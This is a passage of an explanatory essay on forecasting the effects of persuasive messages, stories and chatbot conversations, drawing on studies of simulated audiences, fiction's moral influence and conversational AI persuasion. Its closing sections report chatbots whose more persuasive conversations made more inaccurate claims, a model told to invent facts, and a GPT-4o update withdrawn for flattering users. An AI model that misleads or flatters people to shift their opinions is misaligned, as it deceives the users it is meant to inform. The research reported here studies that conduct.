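This error matters most when estimating the size of the minority who dislike a message. Suppose people rate a message 1 point above the midpoint on average, with a standard deviation of 2. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 31% of people rate it below the midpoint. In a simulated audience with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.8, that share would be about 11%.

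Tsai and Lai also told the models what the original studies had found. GPT-5.4 mini then reproduced the human result for six of seven outcomes, but the standard deviation of its answers was still less than half that of people's. If a company corrects a simulated audience until its averages match past data, the spread may still be wrong.

### Training models on people's responses

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, may work better than changing the prompt. Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They fine-tuned models on responses from 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

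The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-14B. Distance is measured as earth mover's distance, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Accuracy for individuals is 100% minus the average error as a percentage of the scale.

| | Distance from people's answers | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuned on responses | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of people who answered differently | 0.181 | 74.0% |
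| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.203 | 61.2% |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen's forecast of the distribution was no better than assuming that people would divide equally among the answers. Fine-tuning on responses reduced the distance between the forecast and actual distributions by 26%, though Kolluri and colleagues report 36% in the abstract of the conference version.

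The same training made predictions for individuals less accurate. The surgeon example shows how this can happen. A forecaster who predicts "wrong" for everyone has an average error of 1.1 steps on the five-point scale, for an accuracy of 72.5%. A forecaster who draws each person's answer at random from the true distribution gets the spread right, but has an average error of 1.42 steps, for an accuracy of 64.5%. Anyone who chooses a model by its accuracy for individuals may therefore choose one that predicts too little disagreement.

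Kolluri and colleagues estimate that even a fresh sample of people would give answers about 0.125 away from the original ones, which would make 0.151 close to the best possible distance. The 0.125 estimate seems too high, because with an average of almost 500 responses per question and condition, chance alone should typically produce a distance of no more than about 0.02. There may be a lot more room for improvement than they suggest.

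The most relevant result for a campaign comes from a test in which researchers trained Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the conditions in a set of studies and had it predict responses in the rest. Its distance from the actual responses fell from 0.219 to as little as 0.063. A campaign with data on ten arguments could similarly forecast responses to an eleventh. But different messages in the same study often produce similar answers, so a forecaster who copied the responses to the first ten arguments might also score well. Researchers would have to show that the model beats this kind of copying before concluding that it has learned how messages work.

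PHORECAST, the collection of reactions to health posters, may seem closer to measuring an effect because it includes ratings from before and after people saw a poster. Qadri and colleagues asked 1,095 people to rate their concern, motivation and other attitudes on a nine-point scale, showed them some of 37 posters, and asked again. Before training, Llama 3.2 11B predicted the exact rating about 17% of the time, no better than the researchers' random baseline. After training, it was exactly right for about 41% of motivation ratings and within two points for 84%. The two-point margin is generous, since a forecast of 5 would count as correct for any rating from 3 to 7.

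Predicting the later rating also differs from predicting the change, because someone who was already worried about smoking will probably still be worried after seeing a poster. The change itself does not isolate the poster's effect, because there was no control group and only the second set of questions referred to the poster.

The data could still support a better test, since the researchers assigned posters at random. A forecaster could predict which of two posters on the same topic would motivate people more, and whether the difference would vary between smokers and non-smokers. But with about 148 people per poster, a comparison of two posters can reliably detect only differences of at least about a third of a standard deviation. If readers are split into two equal groups, the difference between posters would have to vary between the groups by about two-thirds of a standard deviation to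 be reliably detected.

### Building an interval from past errors

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors, but a forecaster can measure those errors directly. She compares the model's forecasts for some earlier messages, made without knowledge of the results, with the effects that experiments later measured. A method called conformal prediction then uses the errors to calculate a prediction interval for a new message.

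Suppose she has 19 earlier messages. She takes the absolute error of each forecast, which ignores whether it was too high or too low, and sorts them from smallest to largest, in percentage points:

0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 4.6, 5.1, 5.9, 6.8, 8.2, 12.5

For a 90% interval, she uses the 18th smallest error, which is 8.2 points. If her forecast for a new argument is 6.7 points, the interval runs from −1.5 to 14.9.

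She uses the 18th error because the new result will bring the number of errors to 20. If the new message resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, so 90% of the time it will be in one of the first 18, and the interval will contain the result. With *n* earlier messages, the place to use is *n* + 1 multiplied by the desired coverage, rounded up. For 95% coverage she would need the 19th error, which gives an interval from −5.8 to 19.2. For 99% she would need at least 99 earlier messages.

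The method works even if the model is bad or its errors don't follow a bell curve, although a bad model will produce wide intervals. It does require the new message to resemble the old ones, as if it had been picked at random from all 20. If the first 19 concerned recycling and the 20th concerns organ donation, the 90% figure has no clear justification. The method also fails if she chose the new argument because it had the highest forecast out of 100, since that forecast is likely to be too high. If she uses the same 19 messages to correct the model's exaggeration and then to measure its errors, the errors will look too small.

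The 90% is also an average, so the intervals might contain the result 97% of the time for practical arguments and 75% for moral ones. With only 19 messages, she might have collected unusually easy cases by bad luck, and there is about a 5% chance that her intervals will contain fewer than 77% of future results.

The interval predicts the effect that an experiment will measure, including its sampling error, because the past errors also included sampling error. If the earlier experiments had 1,000 people in each group, their results had standard errors of about 2.2 points. A new experiment with 100 in each group would have a standard error of about 7 points, so its result would fall outside the interval much more than 10% of the time. If the new experiment had more people per group than the earlier ones, the interval would be wider than necessary.

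A forecaster can build the same kind of interval for other things experiments measure, such as the share of readers who will answer "very wrong" or the difference in effect between men and women. She can't build one for the share of readers an argument will repel, because nobody has known the true share in any past case.

### Combining people and predictions

If a campaign can afford to survey some people, it can use their answers to correct the model. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) study experiments with predictions for every participant but responses from only some.

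For example, a survey company might hold profiles of 10,000 people. A researcher assigns them at random to the argument for presumed consent or the neutral description, and has a model predict everyone's opinion. She then picks 200 people at random from each group, shows them their assigned text and asks for their opinion.

| | Argument | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted support, everyone | 55% | 43% |
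| Predicted support, people surveyed | 54% | 44% |
| Actual support, people surveyed | 45% | 41% |
| Corrected estimate | 46% | 40% |

The model overestimated support by 9 points among the people who read the argument and by 3 points in the other group, so she subtracts those errors from its corresponding predictions for everyone. This gives an estimated effect of 6 points, compared with 12 from the model alone and 4 from the survey alone. Because she chose the people at random, the correction is right on average however bad the model is.

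How much precision she gains depends on how well the predictions track individual answers. With a correlation of 0.28, as in the survey data of Dillion and colleagues, the predictions can remove at most about 8% of the variance. Her 400 people would then give about as much precision as 434 would without the predictions. She might gain more by asking each person's opinion beforehand, since an earlier answer that has a correlation of 0.8 with the later one would remove 64% of the variance.

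Giving weak predictions full weight can make the estimate less precise. If the predictions vary as much as people's answers do, the simple correction above increases the variance by about 44% when the correlation is 0.28, and it helps only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. Van Loon and Kanopka therefore include versions that adjust the weight on the predictions separately for each group. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) also explores ways to add predictions to an experiment without letting the model's errors bias the result.

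The researcher can apply the same correction to the share of people who choose each answer, and so to the whole spread of responses. She can also apply it within groups, where an uncorrected model may be most misleading. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) explains that a model with a very small average error can still give badly wrong estimates if its errors are related to a characteristic the researcher cares about. For example, a model might overestimate support by 5 points among people who trust doctors and underestimate it by 5 among those who don't. Its overall estimate could be exactly right even though its estimate of the gap between the groups would be 10 points too large.

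Predictions can also narrow the range for the share of readers an argument repels, as the question about trust in doctors did. The researcher would split the audience into people a model predicts will support presumed consent and people it predicts will oppose it, then calculate the bounds within each half. If this split correlated at 0.28 with people's answers and the argument raised support by 6 points in both halves, the upper limit would fall from 40% to about 33%. In the earlier example, asking people whether they trust doctors lowered it to 12%.

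## How the moral influence of novels and films is judged

Critics use almost none of the methods described so far to judge how stories affect people's morals. They read the novel or watch the film, work out what reaction it invites, and praise or condemn it on that basis. Plato did this when he argued that people who enjoy imitating fictional characters will find it easy to copy their bad behaviour. Aristotle was more hopeful and thought drama purified the emotions. Neither had a way to compare people who had seen a play with similar people who hadn't.

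### From the work to the prescribed response

A critic starts from the prescribed response, the reaction a work invites, which may differ from how people actually react. According to Vidmar Jovanović's *Applied Ethical Criticism of Narrative Art* (2021), most philosophers take an approach called perspectivism, in which they identify the moral attitude a work advocates and then evaluate it. An author can convey this attitude without stating it, for example by presenting a character in a way that shows approval of him.

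The film *The Brave One* shows how a critic might use scenes to work out how viewers are meant to respond. Erika loses her fiancé in a violent attack, becomes a vigilante and hunts down the attackers. A detective lets her have her revenge and shields her from the law. In *Evaluating The Prospects of the Third Culture*, Vidmar Jovanović (2026) analyses the film using the philosopher Noël Carroll's view that filmmakers engage us through basic moral concerns about welfare, justice, communal life and purity. On this account, viewers feel for Erika because they recognise that she has suffered a wrong, without having to imagine themselves in her place. A critic could infer from this and the detective's decision that the film invites viewers to want the revenge and to feel uneasy about wanting it.

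Besides sympathy, a critic looks for immersion, which psychologists call narrative transportation. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, define it as a state in which all of a person's mental processes are concentrated on the events of the story, and they trace it to the reader and the situation as well as the story. Point of view matters too, as when Erika's voice-over gives the audience her own account of what she is doing. The order in which characters appear can also affect how people judge them. Grizzard, Francemone and colleagues found in 2020 that a neutral-looking character seemed villainous to people who had just evaluated a clear hero, and heroic to people who had just evaluated a clear villain.

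Like Aristotle, the critic then forecasts how different types of viewer will respond. Someone who thinks private revenge is always wrong may pity Erika but reject the ending, while a devoted fan of revenge films may never feel the unease.

The philosopher Ted Nannicelli has raised two objections to perspectivism, and Vidmar Jovanović thinks its defenders have to answer both. The first is that critics often disagree about what a work means, so they can't be certain which response it prescribes. The second is that they tend to condemn works without showing that anyone was affected. As an example of the first problem, one critic may read *Madame Bovary* as a warning against adultery and another as an exposure of how little freedom women had. Vidmar Jovanović replies that critics shouldn't reduce a novel to a single perspective and should draw on history and psychology to understand it.

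Disagreement among careful readers of *Madame Bovary* can help a forecaster, because other readers may well divide along similar lines. But critics are not typical of the reading public, so the number of critics on each side is a poor guide to how many other readers will take that side.

### What Plantinga claims about viewers

In his introduction to *Screen Stories*, Plantinga argues that films and television are persuasive largely because they stir people's emotions. He proposes an ethics of engagement to replace what he calls estrangement theory, a tradition in film studies that distrusts immersion and mainstream stories. He thinks that tradition has little to offer most viewers.

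OnFiction's *Morality at the Movies* (2014) reports a talk that made four claims about films. Films cue us to judge, believe and feel in certain ways, give us vivid reasons for doing so, and reward us with pleasure, for instance when a cruel character gets what he deserves. They also invite us to transfer those judgments and feelings to real life.

The claim about transfer matters most to a forecaster, and it needs separate evidence because the other three concern what happens during the film. Viewers can cheer for a killer while watching without approving of murder afterwards. The words "cue" and "invite" describe the film, not its effect on viewers, so all four claims could be true of a film that changed nobody.

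Plantinga doesn't appear to regard the matter as settled. According to Calvin University, where he teaches, he and three colleagues set out to learn under what conditions films strongly affect people. His ethical argument may also require less evidence than a forecast does, because it concerns the "cultural ecology" of a place and time, meaning its general wellbeing. Thousands of stories could shape that wellbeing even if no experiment could detect the effect of any one of them.

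The audience researcher Martin Barker (2009) criticized the approach more harshly in a review of Plantinga's earlier book, *Moving Viewers*. He complained that the book deduces responses from theory and ignores research on audiences. Plantinga did not check, for example, that people relate to films mainly through characters before distinguishing five ways in which spectators can align themselves with characters. Barker and Kate Brooks had studied the audience for the action film *Judge Dredd* and found that some viewers had very little interest in the story and came for the spectacular fights. Plantinga answered that Barker and Brooks were too ready to take what spectators said at face value.

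He had a point, since people don't always know what holds their attention. But a theorist who discounts viewers' reports whenever they conflict with his theory can't find out if the theory is wrong.

The publisher's summary of *Moving Viewers* states that Plantinga explains why cinema "may deliver a similar emotional charge for diverse audiences". Friend, Nyhout and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Understanding and Media*, cite experiments that partly support this, in which films synchronised viewers' attention, but they add that nobody has explored the further emotional and social effects. A director may therefore be able to predict where most people will look but not what they will conclude. Viewers who feel the same thing could also reason their way to different judgements. Turvey (2019) argues that practical reasoning, which concerns what people should do, is as important as emotion in our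 ethical response to screen stories. Two people might be equally angry on a character's behalf, but only one might decide that she should have gone to court.

Plantinga's later project tested some of this. Templeton Religion Trust, which supported the work, says it combined questionnaires, eye-tracking and recordings of brain activity. The researchers were especially interested in a film's "reflective afterlife", the thinking and talking people do after watching it. The Trust reports that in *Character Engagement and Moral Understanding in Screen Stories* (2024), the researchers asked viewers to name the most important scene in either *The Truman Show*, which they classed as morally simple, or *The Social Network*, which they classed as morally complex, and asked again two weeks later. Viewers' conclusions about the simple film became more confident over time, while the complex film led to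 more complicated reflection. With only one film of each kind, though, the effect of moral complexity can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the films, such as genre and subject.

Viewers of the same film may also differ in how much they reflect on it afterwards. Jackowski (2024), in *Conflict and Reflection*, reports that people reflect more on films that diverge from their own moral foundations. Earlier work by the same group found that people who are good at inferring what others think and feel understood films' moral content better but reflected on it less.

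### Whether novels make people better

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has made the best-known case that stories influence us morally. She argues that they train us to notice and care about particular people and circumstances that general principles leave out. Friend and colleagues describe a more specific version of her argument from 2013, in which novels prompt readers to take another person's perspective, doing so makes them concerned for that person, and their concern leads them to help. She based the last two steps on experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson.

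Batson's experiments did not test literature, so the first step lacks the support that the others have. Empathy is also biased towards people who resemble us, so a novel that deepens a reader's concern for her own group could make her more prejudiced against another.

Even if every step holds, the final effect may be tiny. Suppose reading a novel raises perspective-taking by 0.3 standard deviations, and in each of the two later steps, a rise of one standard deviation leads to a further rise of 0.3 standard deviations. Reading the novel would then raise helping by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 43,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

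Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997) that immersion in literature does not make us better people, and that the well-read are not noticeably kinder or more honest than anyone else. He also thought that insight into other minds can serve cruel purposes as easily as kind ones. Nussbaum replied a year later, in *Exactly and Responsibly*, that she had made claims about particular novels, such as those of Henry James and Dickens, and had never claimed that literature in general improves its readers.

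Her reply is fair and makes the claim easier to test, but she still needs evidence about those novels. Posner's comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who read a great deal differ from others in many ways, and we can't tell what they would have been like without the books. Both sides lack the direct evidence that the philosopher Greg Currie has asked for, that exposure to literature itself has a positive effect on the people we become.

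Carroll takes a more modest position, which he calls clarificationism. He argues that stories can help us see new connections between moral beliefs we already hold and learn where those beliefs apply. He thinks they can't teach us radically new moral beliefs, because we have to share a story's basic moral assumptions to follow it. For example, a reader of a novel about organ donation may already think that the sick deserve help and that the dead deserve respect. The novel could show her for the first time that these beliefs can conflict.

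If Carroll is right, a questionnaire about general principles would show no change in this reader, so researchers would need to ask her about particular cases. His view also implies that effects will depend heavily on what each reader already knows and believes. This makes clarificationism rather hard to refute, since almost any result is compatible with it unless the critic states beforehand which readers will make which connection.

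The philosopher James Harold favours judging a work's moral flaws by their consequences, but he shows how difficult this is. In *Audiences' Role in Generating Moral Understanding*, he argues that viewers can gain moral understanding from a morally flawed film by reinterpreting it together. The insight then comes partly from the audience, so the film deserves only part of the credit, and another audience might do something worse with the same material. He doubts that there is a clear answer about which interpretation is morally best.

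One reply to Harold is to judge works without asking about their consequences. The philosopher Berys Gaut defends ethicism, the view that an ethical flaw can make a work aesthetically worse whether or not the work corrupts anyone. Vidmar Jovanović accepts that philosophers can have this discussion but doubts that it would matter much to parents, teachers or governments, who want to know how a work affects people. A better reply is that critics can judge a work by its probable effect on a stated audience, which requires them to know how responses differ between audiences.

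### How audiences divide

In *Encoding/Decoding*, first presented in 1973, the sociologist Stuart Hall described three ways audiences can interpret a message. One of his examples is a worker who hears on the news that everybody must accept lower wages in the national interest. If he accepts the message as the broadcaster framed it, Hall calls his reading dominant. If he agrees that the country needs restraint but strikes for better pay at his own factory, his reading is negotiated. If he understands what the broadcaster means but concludes that "national interest" really means the employers' interest, his reading is oppositional.

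Hall's categories are useful because they distinguish disagreement from misunderstanding. The worker in the last case, for example, disagrees with the news but fully understands it. However, the categories come with no estimate of how many people belong to each or of what predicts which reading a person will make.

*All in the Family*, an American comedy of the 1970s, provides some evidence on whether the response a work prescribes predicts how its audience will respond. Its creator, Norman Lear, wanted to ridicule the bigotry of the main character, Archie Bunker, and made this explicit by opening the first episode with a notice calling such prejudices absurd. In 1974 the psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach published a study of teenage and adult viewers. As Harold recounts, bigoted and unbigoted viewers alike found the show funny, but most of the bigoted ones did not see it as satire.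 They identified with Archie, thought that he won the arguments and saw nothing wrong with his racial slurs.

A forecaster could therefore have predicted quite a lot about what each viewer would take from the show by knowing how prejudiced that viewer was, but not by knowing only whether they laughed. The study doesn't establish that the show made anyone more prejudiced.

The television critic Emily Nussbaum (not the philosopher) calls people who watch this way "bad fans". They admire Tony Soprano or Walter White, the murderous leads of *The Sopranos* and *Breaking Bad*, and skip the scenes in which the character's wife objects.

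Audiences can also make a work morally better than critics think it is. White critics mostly praised Steven Spielberg's 1985 adaptation of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, but many Black critics found serious flaws in its portrayal of Black characters. Manthia Diawara argued that it reinforced dangerous prejudices about Black men. Jacqueline Bobo, a scholar who shared many of these objections, interviewed two groups of Black women, nine in California in 1987 and six in the Pacific Northwest in 1988, and found that they largely loved the film.

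The women followed Celie, the abused heroine, from submission to the dinner where she announces she is leaving her husband. One of them described feeling angry, then sad, and finally a little proud of her. Bobo thought that slapstick comedy undercut these moments, but the women seemed to have mentally edited it out. Harold connects this with what the writer bell hooks called the "oppositional gaze", a way for Black women to resist how they are portrayed on screen and imagine other portrayals. In Hall's terms, though, the reading looks closer to negotiated, because the women embraced Celie's story, as the film invites viewers to, and ignored the comedy.

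The groups didn't always agree. In one scene, Celie shaves her husband after he has threatened to kill her if she cuts him. One woman was sure that Celie thought about cutting his throat, and another didn't believe it had crossed her mind. The argument turned into a conversation about how abuse destroys self-esteem. Harold concludes that the film was a site for moral learning, where people could gather and learn from each other, rather than the source of that learning.

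Interviews with fifteen women can show that some viewers interpret the film this way, but not how common that interpretation is. The women had all read the novel too, which may have helped them fill in characters Spielberg left underdeveloped. They were also interviewed in groups, which may have moved them towards agreement. Harold defends the group interviews, arguing that people ordinarily watch and discuss films together.

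The case also shows that demographics can be a poor basis for forecasting. Diawara, Bobo and the women Bobo interviewed are all Black, and Bobo is also a woman, yet their verdicts on the film diverged sharply. A model prompted to answer as "a Black woman in her forties" would have had no good way to choose between Bobo's reading and that of the women she interviewed. Professional training, or what each person had hoped for from the first major Hollywood film of its kind, might have been a better predictor.

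### What experiments have found

*The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition* (Wimmer et al., 2022) reports two experiments on whether fiction improves people's social and moral thinking. In the first, 340 people were randomly assigned to read a short piece of fiction, a true story or an explanatory text without a story. In the second, 104 people read a whole book over seven days and were tested before, straight after and a week later. The experiments used several kinds of measure, some of which did not rely on self-report. Neither experiment detected any difference between fiction and the other texts.

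These results count against large effects but are less informative about small ones. With about 113 people in each group, the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations between two groups. With about 35 in each, the second could reliably detect only differences of about 0.67 standard deviations or more, though adjusting for earlier scores would let it detect smaller ones. Everyone also read something, so the experiments could not detect a benefit that comes from reading of any kind.

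The wider literature also suggests small effects. Friend and colleagues describe a meta-analysis, also led by Wimmer, of 69 experiments and 111 correlational studies on the cognitive benefits of reading fiction. It found small benefits overall, both from brief reading assignments and from a lifetime of reading, but effects on moral cognition were consistently weaker or absent. Most studies were too small to detect small or medium effects.

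The moral influence of novels and films is hard to judge partly because it is unclear what to measure. Friend and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about whether moral understanding is knowledge of right and wrong or a set of practical abilities. In many tests, people rate reasons that somebody else has written, which is a different skill from thinking of reasons themselves. Interviews avoid this problem, but people may score higher just for being articulate.

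Results are more positive when researchers ask the narrower question of whether people come to agree with the point of a particular story. Braddock and Dillard combined experiments of this kind in a 2016 meta-analysis and reported correlations between receiving a story and agreeing with it afterwards. The last column converts these correlations to Cohen's d, assuming groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Correlation | Approximate d |
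|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

A d of 0.39 is about 10 points on a support scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25. That would be a large effect for a single message, and published experiments may exaggerate it. The figure for behaviour comes from only five studies. The averages don't show how long the changes lasted, or whether a plain argument would have worked as well.

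These results are compatible with those of Wimmer and colleagues. A story about a girl who needs a kidney can raise support for organ donation without making its readers more compassionate towards prisoners or the homeless. A forecaster has much better grounds for predicting a change in attitudes to a story's subject than a change in anyone's character.

The moral influence of films is also judged by outcomes close to their subject. In a study reported by DW, the German broadcaster, watching a drama about a wrongly convicted man on death row increased people's empathy for prisoners and their support for reforming the justice system. Friend and colleagues caution that most studies of this kind use a single film, so it is unclear whether another film would have the same effect.

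Elizabeth Levy Paluck's field experiment in Rwanda, published in 2009, comes closer to how people encounter stories in ordinary life. For a year, some communities listened to a radio soap opera about two villages in conflict, written to reduce prejudice and violence after the genocide, while others listened to one about health. Compared with the health group, listeners to the reconciliation drama changed their perceptions of what others around them considered normal on subjects such as intermarriage and trust. They also behaved differently, showing more willingness to dissent openly and to cooperate, but their personal beliefs hardly changed.

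This result would surprise a critic who expects a story to work by persuading each listener of its moral. Listeners seem instead to have learned something about their neighbours, and Paluck's evidence suggests that group discussion played a part, as it did for the women who discussed *The Color Purple*. Someone forecasting the drama's effects from private beliefs alone would have predicted almost no effect and missed the change in conduct.

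PsyPost's *Feeling moved by a film may prompt people to reflect and engage politically* describes three studies. People who felt moved by a film were more likely to think about the issue it portrayed, and people who thought about it were more likely to talk about it and to take or consider political action. These links could arise even if the film had no effect, since people who already care about an issue are easier to move.

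There is much less evidence that stories change people's morals permanently. Vidmar Jovanović takes up Carroll's suggestion that *A Raisin in the Sun*, a play about a Black family in Chicago, might lead someone to abandon racist attitudes, and asks whether the change would last if that person then engaged with a work that encouraged the opposite view. Follow-ups after one or two weeks are too short to show whether it would.

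### Stories written by AI

A critic can read a language model's story like any other. Suppose a model writes one in favour of presumed consent for organ donation. A girl is waiting for a kidney, a young man dies in a road accident, and his parents hesitate while her condition worsens. The story follows the girl throughout and ends with her recovery. The critic would infer that it encourages readers to feel relief at the transplant and impatience with the parents.

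She could then forecast how different audiences will probably read the story. Readers who trust doctors will mostly accept its point. Readers who have recently lost someone may agree that the girl should have the kidney but resent how the story treats the parents, a negotiated reading. Readers who distrust doctors may notice only how quickly the hospital wanted the body. To make the forecast testable by experiment, she would state what share of each group will side with the parents and how far each group's support for presumed consent will move. The evidence gives her some basis for forecasting these readings and a short-term change in support, but very little for predicting whether readers will be kinder a year later.

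Knowing who wrote a story affects how readers respond to it, and a close reading of the text would miss this effect. In *Can AI tell good stories?* (2024), Chu and Liu took stories from earlier persuasion research, had ChatGPT write its own versions, and varied what they told readers about the source. Readers who believed that an AI had written a story were less immersed in it, argued with it more and agreed with it less. A forecast for an AI-written story therefore has to specify whether readers will know that an AI wrote it. Readers may react less to the label as they get used to it.

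Critics who settle disputes about meaning by asking what the author intended will also have trouble with AI-generated stories, because the model's developers did not plan the story and the person who requested it may have typed a single line. This matters less to forecasters, who need to know how people will read the story and can ask them.

AI-written stories may change how people discuss fiction more than how they read it. Fifteen women could meet and argue about what Celie was thinking in *The Color Purple* because they had all seen the same film. If a model writes a new story for every reader, each story is still a fixed text that a critic could analyse, but nobody else will have read it, so the reader will have no one to discuss it with.

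## How conversation changes the forecasting problem

Unlike a story that a model writes for a single reader, a conversation with a chatbot doesn't exist until the user starts typing, and the user writes part of it. The table compares a chatbot with a novel and shows how far the analogy holds.

| Feature | Novel | Chatbot | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | One for everybody | A new one in each conversation | Only for habits that recur across conversations |
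| Choice of subject | The author's | Mostly the user's | No |
| Objections | The author answers those she foresaw | The model answers those the user raises | Partly |
| Advice | Rarely about the reader's own life | Often about the user's own life | Only for fables and other teaching stories |
| Length of exposure | Hours, with a fixed end | Minutes to years, with no fixed end | Fairly well for long-running serials |
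| Public criticism | Readers can discuss the same text | Few other people see the conversation | For the model, but not for one conversation |

A chatbot will discuss a user's own marriage, and its reply will look like advice from someone who knows the facts. Audiences have always had some control over fiction, but it can't respond to their circumstances. Fans who admire Tony Soprano can skip the scenes in which his wife objects, but they can't discuss their own marriages with him. Readers of a novel have to decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and they may decide that it doesn't.

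The public can still criticize a chatbot, but this criticism is about how the model tends to behave across conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them. They had not read one another's conversations, but they could put their own questions to the same model and compare the answers.

### Games and interactive fiction

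In video games and interactive fiction, players choose among options the designers wrote. A critic can play again and choose differently, which she can't do with somebody else's conversation.

Players' choices are partly predictable. Weaver and Lewis (2012) had 75 people play the opening of the video game *Fallout 3*. Most treated its characters much as they would treat real people, and players' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire helped predict their choices. A forecaster who knows something about the players can therefore predict some of what they will see.

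It is less clear that choosing makes a story more influential. Peng, Lee and Heeter (2010) found that people who played *Darfur Is Dying*, a game about refugees, became more willing to help than people who read a text with the same information. But the game also had pictures, which may explain the difference. Steinemann and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of choice better, using a yoked design with 634 people. Some made the choices in an interactive story, while others followed paths that those players had chosen. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they then did to help others.

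### Variation between readers and between transcripts

When everybody reads the same argument, its effects can differ only because readers differ. In conversation, people also receive different replies. The law of total variance separates the spread of effects into two parts:

variance of effects = average variance within transcripts + variance between the transcripts' average effects

A fixed text is like a single transcript, so the last term is zero.

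In the invented example below, a chatbot argues for presumed consent for organ donation, and only two transcripts are possible. One is about the lives that donated organs save, and the other answers worries that doctors might give up on a patient too soon. Half the audience trusts doctors. Support is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the effect on support and the share of the audience it applies to.

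| | Transcript about lives saved | Transcript about doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts doctors | 6 points (45%) | 8 points (5%) |
| Distrusts doctors | −2 points (5%) | 0 points (45%) |

Of the people who get the transcript about lives saved, nine in ten move by 6 points and one in ten by −2, so their average is 5.2 and their variance is 5.76. People who get the transcript about doctors move by 0.8 points on average, with the same variance. Each average is 2.2 points from the overall average of 3, so the variance between the two groups is 2.2², or 4.84. The total variance is 5.76 + 4.84 = 10.6, which is a standard deviation of about 3.3 points.

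The table shows that, for every reader, talking about doctors works 2 points better than talking about lives saved. An evaluator who compared the two transcripts would conclude instead that talking about lives saved works better, by 4.4 points, because readers partly choose their transcripts. The people who bring up doctors are the ones who distrust them and are hard to persuade on either subject. Making the chatbot talk only about doctors would raise the average effect from 3 points to 4, while making it talk only about lives saved would lower it to 2.

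Conversation does not necessarily widen the spread of effects. A fixed text about lives saved would move half of this audience by 6 points and half by −2, giving a variance of 16. The conversations have a smaller variance because most distrustful people get the transcript that suits them better, while most trusting people get the weaker one. If these shares were reversed, the average would still be 3 points, but the variance would be 23.4.

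Real transcripts are harder to analyse because nearly every one is unique. The evaluator has to group similar transcripts, and the variance between groups depends on how she sorts them. She also has no proper comparison for each group, since she can't tell which people in the control group would have asked about doctors. She could ask everyone beforehand what worries them about the policy, or randomly assign the subjects that the model raises. It would also help to use a yoked design, in which she shows one person's conversation to another to see whether it has the same effect on someone who didn't help write it.

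### What interaction and tailoring add

The largest study of conversational persuasion found that conversation makes AI considerably more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the person adds very little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some other participants instead read a 200-word argument by the same model.

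| Effect on agreement, in points out of 100 | Written message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 |

Conversation increased the effect by about half for both models. (The paper gives the increase for GPT-4o as 41%, but its figures imply 48%.) A nine-minute conversation contains much more argument than a 200-word message, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from answering the user. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

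Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to each participant. They put the participant's opinion and reasons for it in the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with such information, and used it to choose between possible replies. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. The researchers take this as evidence that people respond in broadly similar ways. The small gain may also mean that the models made poor use of the information, or that the untailored conversations were already fairly personal, because participants could say what they thought.

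Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, mattered more than the computing power used in the initial training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers predict that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add about 1.6 points.

The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-weight models, which averaged 7.3 points without it. The predictions must therefore contain some information about how people respond, although the gain was only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial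 models.

The instructions given to the models also mattered. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use moral reframing did significantly worse than those given the simple instruction to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this may reflect how models carry out the technique, so it doesn't show that reframing fails when people use it.

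More persuasive conversations tended to be less accurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. The false claims don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Combining the most effective methods would shift people's opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

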